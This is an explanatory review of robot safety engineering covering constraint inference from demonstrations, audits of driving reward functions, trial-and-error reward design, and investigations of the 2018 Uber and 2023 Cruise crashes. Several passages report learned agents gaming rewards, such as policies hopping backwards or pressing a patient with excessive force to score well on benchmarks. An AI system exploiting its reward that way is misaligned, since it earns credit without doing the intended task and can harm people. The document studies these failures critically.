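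### A dislike or a ban

The couriers might take the long route because the corridor is forbidden or because they dislike it. A dislike worth more than 4 points per trip explains the detour as well as a ban does, since the short route then returns less than the long route's 2 points. Suppose one learner infers a ban and another infers a penalty of 5 points for using the corridor. Roadworks then lengthen the long route from 8 to 12 steps.

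| Situation | Short route with penalty | Long route | Choice with penalty | Choice with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1 | 2 | Long | Long |
| Roadworks | 1 | −2 | Short | Long |

Both robots copy the couriers perfectly until something changes. Liu and colleagues make this argument using two paths worth 10 and 9 points, and conclude that a ban carries over to new rewards and dynamics while a penalty may not. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows more generally that, in a single environment and under certain assumptions, a constrained problem has the same solution as an ordinary one with a suitable penalty. The penalty is not guaranteed to work if the physics or the constraints change. The equivalence also requires a term in the objective that leaves only one best policy, which rules out ties like the delivery robot's at a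 collision penalty of 40.

Whether the ban is the better guess depends on why the couriers avoid the corridor. If the corridor is full of patients, the robot with the penalty becomes dangerous as soon as the roadworks start. If the corridor is only noisy, the robot with the ban loses 3 points per delivery with no safety benefit.

Penalties also have an advantage over bans, because they can account for people breaking rules when they have a reason to. Suppose the couriers use the corridor in 1 trip out of 20. A ban can't explain those trips, but under Scobee and Sastry's assumption, a penalty of about 7 points would produce that rate. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) and *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) both treat learned constraints as penalties of this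 kind. In the 2021 paper's grid experiments, an agent loses 4 points for each straight move and 50 for each violation, so an agent that maximises this reward will break a rule once to save 13 straight moves. That trade-off may be sensible for a rule against walking on the grass, but not for one against hitting a person.

More varied demonstrations narrow the range of explanations. If the couriers keep to the long route during the roadworks, their dislike must be worth more than 8 points, and if they took an even longer detour, that minimum would rise. However, no finite set of recordings can distinguish a ban from a sufficiently strong dislike, so someone has to ask the couriers which it is or decide for them.

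### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even when the constraint is a true ban, the learner may recover a different rule from the one the demonstrators had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show in theory and experiments that constraint inference finds the states where failure is inevitable as well as those where it has already happened. Careful demonstrators avoid both kinds of state, so their recordings do not distinguish between them.

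For example, the cart from the section on safety filters must stay below position 1 and needs a distance of 0.5 to stop from a speed of 1. A good driver is therefore never at position 0.7 with that speed, even though 0.7 is within the limit, so the learner will treat this state as forbidden.

The inferred constraint is useful for the same cart, because its next policy learns to brake in time. Massiani and colleagues recommended the same for penalties. But the constraint depends on the brakes. A cart with brakes twice as strong could stop in time from position 0.7, so the constraint is too strict for it. At a speed of 1, a cart with brakes half as strong needs a distance of 1 to stop. It can no longer avoid crossing the limit from position 0.3, yet the constraint learned from the first cart allows this state.

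The transfer tests by Anwar and colleagues could not reveal this problem for the simple robot because its constraint took only position as input. To move a learned constraint to a heavier robot, an engineer would need to recover the underlying limit and recalculate the unsafe states for that robot.

### Rules that an engineer can read

A constraint learned by a neural network is hard to inspect. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) learn rules that a person can read in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*. Their method describes each moment of a demonstration by a few numbers, such as speed and distance to the nearest hazard. A decision tree then splits the range of each number into intervals, which form boxes around the experts' data. Everything outside the boxes is forbidden, and each violation counts as 1 point. Unlike the methods above, this step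 needs neither the demonstrator's reward nor a simulator.

The first set of rules is far too long, so the researchers shorten it after training a policy with it. They delete rules that the policy hardly ever tried to break, on the grounds that a rule matters only if breaking it would increase the reward. In a simple navigation example, one rule out of six remained, and it covered most of the forbidden area. This method applies Scobee and Sastry's reasoning in reverse order and has the same weakness. It would delete a rule about the loading yard because going through the yard is slow, and the robot would lack that rule if the yard later became the quickest route.

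Baert and colleagues justify the boxes with a theorem about convex sets, in which the average of any two safe points is also safe. They wrongly state that joining boxes preserves this property. The two boxes in their navigation example form an L, and the point halfway between its two ends lies in the forbidden area. The experiments do not depend on the theorem, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the method.

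The experiments tested whether the rules carry over between two simulated robots, a simple one called Point and a two-wheeled one called Car, and between two tasks. One task was to reach a goal and the other was to push a box to it, both without touching hazards. The demonstrations came from robots trained with the true constraints. The cost in the table measures violations of those constraints, averaged over ten training runs.

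| Rules learned from | Used to train | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reaching a goal | Point, reaching a goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car, reaching a goal | Point, reaching a goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
| Point, pushing a box | Point, reaching a goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Car, reaching a goal | Car, reaching a goal | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Point, reaching a goal | Car, reaching a goal | 4.9 | 35.1 |
| Point, pushing a box | Point, pushing a box | 0.6 | 26.2 |
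| Point, reaching a goal | Point, pushing a box | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Baert and colleagues report that rules transferred best from another robot on the same task, but even then the results were mixed. With rules learned from the Car robot, the Point robot kept 88% of its reward, but its cost rose by 47%. With Point's rules, Car's cost barely changed, but it lost two thirds of its reward. Rules from another task did worse. Rules learned from reaching a goal were too lenient for pushing a box and doubled the cost, while rules learned from pushing were so strict that Point hardly reached any goals. The rules also can't be better than the behaviour they are learned from, and pushing is a hard task on which the demonstrators themselves earned little reward.

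The researchers then used recordings of human drivers on German motorways. Cars trained with the learned rules left the road less often and had fewer collisions than cars trained on a plain reward. They also did better than cars trained on a reward that other researchers had designed by hand, with penalties for both events. This is encouraging for inferred rules, but part of the advantage may be due to the training algorithm, because the hand-designed reward used fixed penalties while the learned rules had an adjustable multiplier.

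Because the rules are readable, people can check them. Some make sense, such as minimum distances to the edges of the road and to the cars ahead and behind. Another forbids speeds below 20.67, or about 74 km/h if the unit is metres per second. The recorded drivers probably had no reason to go slower, but a car in a traffic jam does, and this rule would penalise it for braking. Baert and colleagues themselves question a rule that pushes the car out of the right-hand lane. A neural network trained on the same data could contain similar errors, but people couldn't find them by reading the network.

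### Labels for whole runs and rules about order

Some behaviour is hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) therefore learn from recorded stretches of behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe as a whole, so nobody has to mark the step that went wrong or score the harm.

This also covers rules that depend on the past. A hospital robot might be allowed into a clean storeroom unless it has just come from an isolation ward, and its current position doesn't show where it has been. Low and Kumar use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward, to estimate the probability that each step is safe. The probability for the whole run is the product:

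P(run is safe) = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_T

The probability that a run is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps, so 100 steps at 99.9% give about 90%, and lowering one of them to 1% brings the result below 1%. This lets the network learn which steps make a run unsafe from labels on whole runs. The policy must then maximise the reward while keeping the average probability of a safe run above a chosen threshold. It also receives the network's summary of the past, and a version without this summary could not fully satisfy the constraint.

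Low and Kumar report that the method satisfied complicated rules in a range of simulated tasks. However, the labels came from a fixed criterion in the software, not from people, so the experiments do not show how well the method works when two people disagree about a label. The recordings came from robots that had learned without any constraint, and collecting such data on a physical robot would mean letting it behave unsafely first.

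*ILCL* (2025) infers rules about the order of events from demonstrations alone. In four simulated tasks, it had the lowest violation rates of the methods compared in the training environments, with rewards close to the experts'. In a wiping task, a method that learned only a reward broke the rule in 21% of cases, the lowest rate among the comparison methods, but it also wiped badly. Some learners earned higher rewards than the experts. The researchers treated this as a sign of failure, because a robot that outscores careful experts has probably dropped one of their constraints. The same check would have caught the agent that collected points on one golden tile. After learning a rule about stable contact in simulation, a real robot arm also followed it while inserting a peg into a shallow hole, but the researchers did not measure violation rates in this demonstration.

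### What people leave behind in a room

Sometimes nobody has recorded any behaviour for the robot to learn from. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that people have already been living and working in the rooms a robot enters. If a fragile vase is still standing in the middle of a busy room, the people there have probably been walking around it.

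Their algorithm considers many possible reward functions for a person, Alice, who was in the room before the robot. For each one it calculates how likely her behaviour was to lead to the room's present state s₀, by adding up all the histories that could have produced it:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history ending in s₀ | θ)

θ is a list of weights, for example on the number of broken vases. The algorithm chooses the weights that best explain the state of the room, given a weak prior on the weights' size, and adds the resulting reward to the designer's.

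Suppose a careless courier would knock over a vase on 1 trip in 10. After 50 careless trips, the vase would have about a 0.5% chance of still standing, so finding it intact is strong evidence that the couriers were careful. A vase in a side room that no courier enters would survive either way, so the robot learns nothing from it.

Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with three alternatives in small grid worlds. One followed the written reward alone. Another added a penalty for any change to the room, and the last added a penalty for making states harder to reach, which mostly discourages irreversible changes.

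| Test | Written reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Fragile toy train that moves | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Apples to collect, no written reward | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions it | Passed | Partly | Partly | Passed |
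| Train needs a battery, reward omits it | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Vase that Alice never came near | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

The robot penalized for change immediately broke the toy train to stop it from moving. Neither penalty could handle the batteries when the reward omitted them, because using up a battery is an irreversible change that Alice wants. The new algorithm inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted batteries used to keep the train running.

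In the last test, the vase was far from Alice's route but on the robot's. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot walked over the vase. When the researchers told the algorithm only that Alice could have started anywhere, the robot avoided the vase. Some of her possible routes passed the vase, so finding it intact was evidence that she had avoided breaking it. The results also depended on how long the algorithm assumed Alice had been there. If it assumed too short a stay, it learned little. If it assumed too long a stay, it still learned what to avoid, but it inferred that Alice did not care for apples because she had collected only two in that time.

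Shah and colleagues say that their tests are greatly simplified. They gave the robot an exact model of its environment and chose the features themselves, including one for broken vases. A household robot would first have to learn that vases can break. The inferred reward also tends to favour keeping the room as it is, which conflicts with most tasks, so the researchers had to tune the balance between the inferred reward and the written one. The designer of a real robot would have to find this balance without knowing the true reward.

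*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) removed some of these simplifications. Its method learns its own features and a model that simulates human actions backwards in time. Given a single state from a skilled policy, the method reproduced the skill on simulated robots. This shows that the idea works beyond grids for learning what to do. The original aim, learning what to leave alone, is harder to test because a robot can imitate a movement well and still ignore everything around it.

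### Large robot models and successful demonstrations

Vision-language-action models learn mainly by imitating successful demonstrations, so their training data contains few constraint violations. A model can copy the demonstrators' caution, but the recordings do not distinguish rules from habits. A new instruction can also send the robot past objects that no demonstrator came near. Engineers can add a constraint during fine-tuning, give the robot written rules, or put a safety layer between the model and the motors. The experiments with smaller systems show some difficulties with each of these methods.

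Constrained fine-tuning needs a cost that measures harm, and a cost inferred from demonstrations may be specific to the demonstrated task. With the rules of Baert and colleagues, changing the task from reaching a goal to pushing a box doubled the true cost. A model that accepts spoken instructions changes tasks constantly, so its fine-tuning would have to cover many tasks. The whole-run labels that Low and Kumar use could supply a cost without demonstrations, but only if some of the labelled runs are unsafe.

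A user can change written rules without retraining the robot. Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (2021). They paid people online to describe constraints in their own words and collected 984 descriptions for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. Some limited how often the agent could enter a dangerous area, and others set a minimum distance from one. A third group depended on what the agent had already done, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass".

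One part of their system translates the sentence and the agent's view into a map of forbidden squares and a limit on the number of violations. A second part uses this map to choose actions. During training, the agent received a penalty for each violation. In the test, it received no penalties and had to learn a new task under sentences it had never seen. In the grid world, for instance, the new task changed the value of a key from 3 points to −3. The researchers reserved a fifth of the sentences for this test, but these expressed the same kinds of constraint as the training sentences.

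The system earned up to 11 times the reward of earlier approaches and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations. These figures are the best cases. Yang, Hu and colleagues describe the benchmark as far from solved, especially for complicated sentences and tasks that require memory or planning. A large pretrained model would probably understand the sentences better, but it would still have to connect them to what its cameras show and to movements it has rarely or never practised, such as stopping halfway through a task.

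A run-time safety layer works with any policy, including one that does not follow its instructions, but someone has to define the safe set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) proposes learning this set from experts. The method trains a classifier to distinguish the states that experts visit from those that a reward-maximizing policy visits, then retrains the policy under the resulting constraint. It uses the final constraint to train a barrier function for a safety filter.

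This would let careful demonstrations protect a robot even when its main model has failed to learn from them. The result of Qadri and colleagues also applies here. If the demonstrations come from a robot with better brakes or a lighter arm, the filter may intervene too late for the new robot to stop. If they come from several robots, a state that is safe for one may already make failure unavoidable for another, so the filter must account for which robot it is protecting.

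## Audits of published reward functions

Anyone can check a published reward function before a robot trains on it, whereas the rules behind a demonstration have to be guessed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked the reward functions in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They took every such paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and added some from respected venues for autonomous driving. They picked ten arbitrarily for closer study and wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers.

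### Eight checks

| Check | Question | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward include hints about how to drive? | 13 of 19 did |
| Order of preference | Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | How many crashes does it accept before parking scores better? | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenager causes |
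| Learnable loopholes | Do trained cars have bad habits that earn reward? | One known case, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Does it leave out an outcome that matters, such as passenger comfort? | No count |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until training went well? | Yes, for all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
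| Incomplete description | Can a reader reconstruct the whole problem? | Only for 1 of 10 |

Failing any of the first four checks shows that the reward function has a fault, while failing one of the others only suggests that it might. Knox and colleagues found few loopholes, and they suspect this is because the designers had already noticed the obvious ones and adjusted the reward to remove them.

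### Crashing compared with staying parked

Knox and colleagues tested the order of preference by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked. They left out one of the ten papers because a collision seemed impossible in its task. Seven of the other nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. One, from the paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per metre of progress. On a 1 km trip, the car that crashes halfway gets 501 points and the parked car 0. Another of the seven was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it should not be judged by real-world safety standards.

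The remaining two reward functions rank the parked car above the crash, but they could still accept a lot of risk. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the indifference point, the accident rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average return. If p is the share of trips that succeed, this is where

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two reward functions comes from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. It subtracts 0.01 points for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a crossing of about 20 metres that takes 4 seconds.

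| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | 10 steps × −0.01 − 10 | −10.1 |
| Parked until the 20-second time limit | 100 steps × −0.01 | −1 |
| Successful crossing | 20 steps × −0.01 + 1 | 0.8 |

Solving for p gives (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. Counting the half crossing that ends in the crash, the car covers 5.56 × 20 metres, or 0.11 km, per collision. Any car that drives further than that between collisions scores better than a parked one. Solving the same equation for the penalty, with a known accident rate, gave the delivery robot's break-even penalty of 40 points.

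An indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash. A crash at the intersection scores 10.9 points less than a successful crossing, and each second of waiting loses only 0.05 points, so a car that maximises this reward would wait up to about 2 seconds to avoid a 1% risk of collision, but not even one second to avoid a 0.1% risk.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per collision. They took the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the added risk from alcohol. Even the most cautious of the nine reward functions would accept a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drivers. It belongs to LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and its indifference point is 1.02 km per collision. (The appendix gives the return for a crash as −515.71, but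 the reward formula gives about −2,342, which is the value that leads to 1.02 km.)

The factor of 2,000 is uncertain because it depends on the assumed collision speed. The LeTS-Drive penalty grows with the square of the speed, and the calculation assumes a collision at 1.35 m/s, about walking pace. Many collisions at that speed would never be reported to the police. At 10 m/s, with everything else unchanged, the same formula gives about 45 km.

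The result also depends on how the parked car is scored. LeTS-Drive subtracts 1 point per second, and Knox and colleagues stopped the count at 120 seconds, although reaching that limit is not a real ending in the original task. Without a limit, staying parked for more than 39 minutes would score worse than crashing. If refusing the trip scored 0, the car would never drive, because even a successful trip scores −31.

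Knox and colleagues expected their qualitative results to hold under other assumptions. They do for the intersection reward, where scoring a refused trip as 0 raises the indifference point only to 0.26 km, but not for LeTS-Drive, so its ranking as the most cautious reward function is uncertain. The finding that seven of the nine reward functions rank a guaranteed crash above staying parked is stronger, because it doesn't depend on accident statistics.

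### Hints about how to drive

In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function scored how the car drove as well as the outcome. Some rewarded overtaking, and others penalised changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or turning the steering wheel. Researchers call this reward shaping. It can speed up learning because the car gets feedback long before it arrives or crashes, but it can also change which policy earns the most reward. For example, a penalty for changing lanes gives the car a reason to stay close to a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

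Known methods can add such hints without changing which policies are best, but the designer must write the hints separately from the true reward. The ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely included eight of the 13. None of the eight made this separation or discussed a guarantee that the best policies would stay the same. Only two acknowledged using shaping.

A designer might defend a small collision penalty on the grounds that a car crashes so often early in training that a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that the right penalty for early training depends on how well the car currently drives, whereas the true reward describes the task and shouldn't change with the car's skill. They suggest setting the true penalty to reflect acceptable risk in the real world, starting training with a smaller one, and raising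 it to the true value as the car improves. A better starting policy could also help.

They did not test this schedule, though results with walking robots whose limits tightened during training offer some support for it. A penalty large enough for road safety could still make learning difficult. The collision penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to set the standard at one collision per 2,000 km, roughly the rate for the drunk teenage drivers. Massiani and colleagues warned that very large penalties can cause numerical problems, so a separate limit on collisions may be more practical.

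### What a complete problem description must report

Knox and colleagues checked each of the ten papers for the reward function, the discount factor, the rules for ending a run and the length of a time step. Only one paper described all four thoroughly. The missing details can change which behavior is optimal under the same reward function.

In the intersection task, a reader who assumed steps of 0.1 seconds instead of 0.2 would double the penalty per second and calculate an indifference point of 73 metres per collision instead of 111. Isele and co-workers also raised the time limit from 20 seconds to 60 when something blocked the car's view, which increases the penalty for staying parked from 1 point to 3. If a crossing still takes 4 seconds, the indifference point falls to 47 metres. Crossing can therefore have a higher collision rate and still score better than staying parked at the intersections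 where the car can see less.

How quickly a discount factor shrinks future rewards depends on the length of the time step. At 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after 69 steps, which is 2.3 seconds in the racing game and 138 seconds in a highway system that makes one decision every 2 seconds. The one fully described paper used a discount factor of 0.9 and steps of 0.1 seconds, so its 100-point penalty for hitting a pedestrian counts for about half a point when the collision is 5 seconds away.

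Rules for ending a run can also act as a hidden penalty. One of the urban-driving papers gives up to 1 point per 0.1-second step and subtracts 1 point when a run ends. Training runs continued until something went wrong, so a crash lost the car that 1 point plus all its later reward, which is worth up to 100 points at the paper's discount factor of 0.99.

Knox and colleagues did not ask about safety filters or starting states, but the experiments in earlier sections suggest that papers should describe these too. The delivery robot, for example, learned different routes with and without a filter, even with the same reward function. If a paper printed the reward function but left out the filter, readers who followed it would build a robot that behaves differently. Starting states can also affect what a robot learns. The drone's filtered training runs all began in recoverable states, so the drone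 couldn't learn from them what to do in worse ones.

On this reasoning, a complete description would also cover:

- every filter, blocked action and low-level limit, and whether it stays on after training;
- whether the training record contains the proposed or the executed action, and any correction penalty;
- when people stepped in, and how training used their interventions;
- where runs start, and whether a time-out counts as a failure.

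### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Trial and error is common outside driving research too. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. Typically they train a robot, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. The final reward function may then suit one learning algorithm and its settings but work badly with others, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting.

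Researchers trained Q-learning agents in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The researchers tested 5,196 reward functions and ranked them by the resulting true score, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Some of this difference is expected, because the discount factor can change which policy is best as well as how quickly the agent learns it.

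Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. With one reward function, the average score over training was 232,055 out of a possible million with DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and 107 with A2C.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning an hour to write a reward function for this task and choose an algorithm. Sixteen submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong for at least some positions of the food and water. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that a reward function they had discarded did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms.

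The most common mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed and forget that the agent adds up the scores. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the scores looks sensible. Staying there earns 0.3 points on most steps and avoids the risk of getting thirsty on the way to the food.

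The study covers a single toy task with no safety rules, and seven of the participants were undergraduates. Experienced engineers with more time might do better, but a real robot's task is much harder to specify. The researchers varied algorithms and settings but not safeguards. Still, a designer who tunes a reward with a safety filter on never sees how the robot would behave without it, so the reward could plausibly overfit to the filter in the same way.

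In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. A robot that meets a new kind of terrain would then act cautiously instead of assuming that the reward function still applies. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this view, since many of their participants' reward functions worked only in some layouts. People may also prefer other ways of stating a task. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) found that users did about equally well with goals and rewards but overwhelmingly preferred to state goals.

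### Later reviews and automatic checks

A later review of driving rewards found many of the same problems. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, report that many papers subtract the same amount for any collision, whether the car scrapes a post or hits a pedestrian at high speed. Several papers omit comfort, and none of the reviewed rewards adapts to the driving context.

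The review also criticises papers that add up the terms for safety, progress and comfort for giving them all the same weight. This is not quite right, because the size of each term acts as a weight. LeTS-Drive adds its terms without weights, but it subtracts at least 500 points for a collision and 0.1 for each time step. An indifference point takes these sizes into account, so it is a better test than looking for explicit weights.

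In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues recommend a continuous penalty for risky driving, for example when the car would hit the one ahead within a few seconds. This is in tension with the earlier audit, in which Knox and colleagues classed a reward for keeping away from other vehicles as shaping. A designer could follow both by adding the risk penalty to help training while keeping it separate from the true reward.

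Abouelazm and colleagues found only one method for validating reward functions, the set of eight checks, which people have to apply by hand. They suggest searching automatically for critical traffic situations. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) had already tried a similar method, which looks for test environments where a proposed reward leads to bad behaviour. In one example, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles, a scene that a simple measure of difficulty would have rated as easy. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) automates a different check by measuring how well a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. The measure can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

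Language models now also write reward functions, and researchers often judge the results by the rewards that come with robot benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined some of these rewards. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoids, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and human raters found the movements of all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple programs that scored about as well on the walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

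A more worrying case came from Assistax, a benchmark for robots that help patients. A robot scored well at scratching an itch even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300 kg object. It scored poorly on a separate reward that represents the patient's preferences. Only two people rated the videos, both co-authors on the paper, so the ratings are weak evidence about naturalness in general. The force and the two hand-written programs show faults in the benchmark rewards without depending on subjective ratings.

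### A poor reward inside a safe system

A reward audit can't show that a robot is dangerous, because a safeguard outside the reward function may prevent the harm. For instance, a force limit in a physical robot's arm controller could protect a patient.

Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, describe a motorway car whose reward weights they set by trial and error. When the car's desired speed is 21 m/s, it loses 12.5 points for each second it follows a vehicle at 16 m/s. It loses 21 points for closing to the minimum safe distance, which the formula treats as a collision, and more if the gap shrinks further. An auditor would worry that the car therefore loses more for spending two seconds behind the slower vehicle than for just reaching the minimum safe distance.

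The system also had safety rules outside the reward function. In training and testing, one rule blocked lane changes that would immediately cause a collision. The researchers also tested the finished policy with a second set of rules, which made the car brake when it approached the vehicle ahead too fast and cancelled other risky lane changes. Without the second set, the car collided in 2 to 4% of one-minute simulations, or about once every 30 to 60 km. With the second set and the same reward function, it had no collisions and was at most 1% slower.

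The system's safety is also less certain than its zero collisions suggest. The rules assume that no other vehicle stops suddenly, and the simulations with the rules switched on total only about 1,300 km, less than the roughly 2,000 km that drunk teenage drivers would cover per collision in the comparison by Knox and colleagues.

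## Investigations and rules for deployed robots

The motorway car's extra rules prevented every collision in simulation. On public roads, companies have switched such safeguards off, delayed them, or designed them for the wrong situation. Official investigations of two crashes, in 2018 and 2023, reconstructed what each safeguard did in the seconds before and after impact.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's test software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Three safeguards might have stopped the car: Volvo's own emergency braking, the braking in Uber's software, and the operator in the driver's seat.

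| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 44.6–44.8 | The label alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The label is "other" again, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The software predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay |
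| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough. But whenever the software changed how it classified her, it discarded her earlier positions and could no longer tell that she was moving across the road. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for this.

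Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The operator got no warning when it began. After the delay, the software braked hard only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, the car slowed gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

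At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. A rough calculation, ignoring brake lag, suggests that even without the delay, a car braking from that moment within Uber's limits would still have hit at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39 mph, because the braking force could only build up slowly. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and raised the limit on the build-up to 20 m/s³. With both changes, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

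Volvo's emergency braking was off because Uber's software disabled it whenever the computer was driving. The companies gave the NTSB two reasons: their radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, using 20 variations in the woman's path and speed. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but when a British test centre repeated the scenario on a track, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system's braking command took priority.

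That left the operator, who spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before the impact. NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. The operator had completed the same route 73 times under computer control, and NTSB describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of supervising automation.

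### San Francisco, October 2023

Five years later, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, injured a pedestrian twice, the second time with a manoeuvre intended to reduce risk. A human-driven Nissan hit her first and threw her into the taxi's lane. The taxi braked 0.25 seconds before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

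Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that software called the Collision Detection Subsystem determined whether the car pulled over or stayed put, based on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In this case, the software wrongly registered an impact from the side. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why and filed the analysis with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The software's estimate of the woman's position was inaccurate at the moment of impact, so it triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and should have had no further to go, but because of a labelling error in its map, the software did not accept the lane as a stopping place.

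The error was in the software's estimate of the woman's location. The software had also repeatedly lost and regained its classification of her as a pedestrian, but Exponent found that this did not affect the pull-over, because the rules for what to do after a collision treated everything except vehicles the same way.

The dragging ended because her body held back the car. One wheel turned at a different rate from the others, which triggered a fault mode that stopped the car. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff in Arizona had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then.

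Exponent and Koopman reach compatible conclusions about the first impact because they judge the car by different standards. Exponent compared it with a reasonable human driver, who it concluded would probably not have avoided the impact either. Koopman considers what the car's brakes could do. He emphasises that the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, and that companies promote these cars for their fast reactions. The comparison with a human driver counts against the car for the dragging, since Exponent writes that an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

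Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed it so that the car would have stayed where it was. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had ceased operating by then.

### Learned and hand-written parts

The investigators analysed sensors, predictions, rules and people, and did not trace either crash to a reward function, so neither is a clear test of reward-trained behaviour.

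| Part of the system | Effect in the crash | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: labelling of objects | Label kept changing | Probably learned |
| Uber: discarding earlier positions | No reliable prediction of her path | Hand-written |
| Uber: delay and braking limits | No hard braking | Hand-written |
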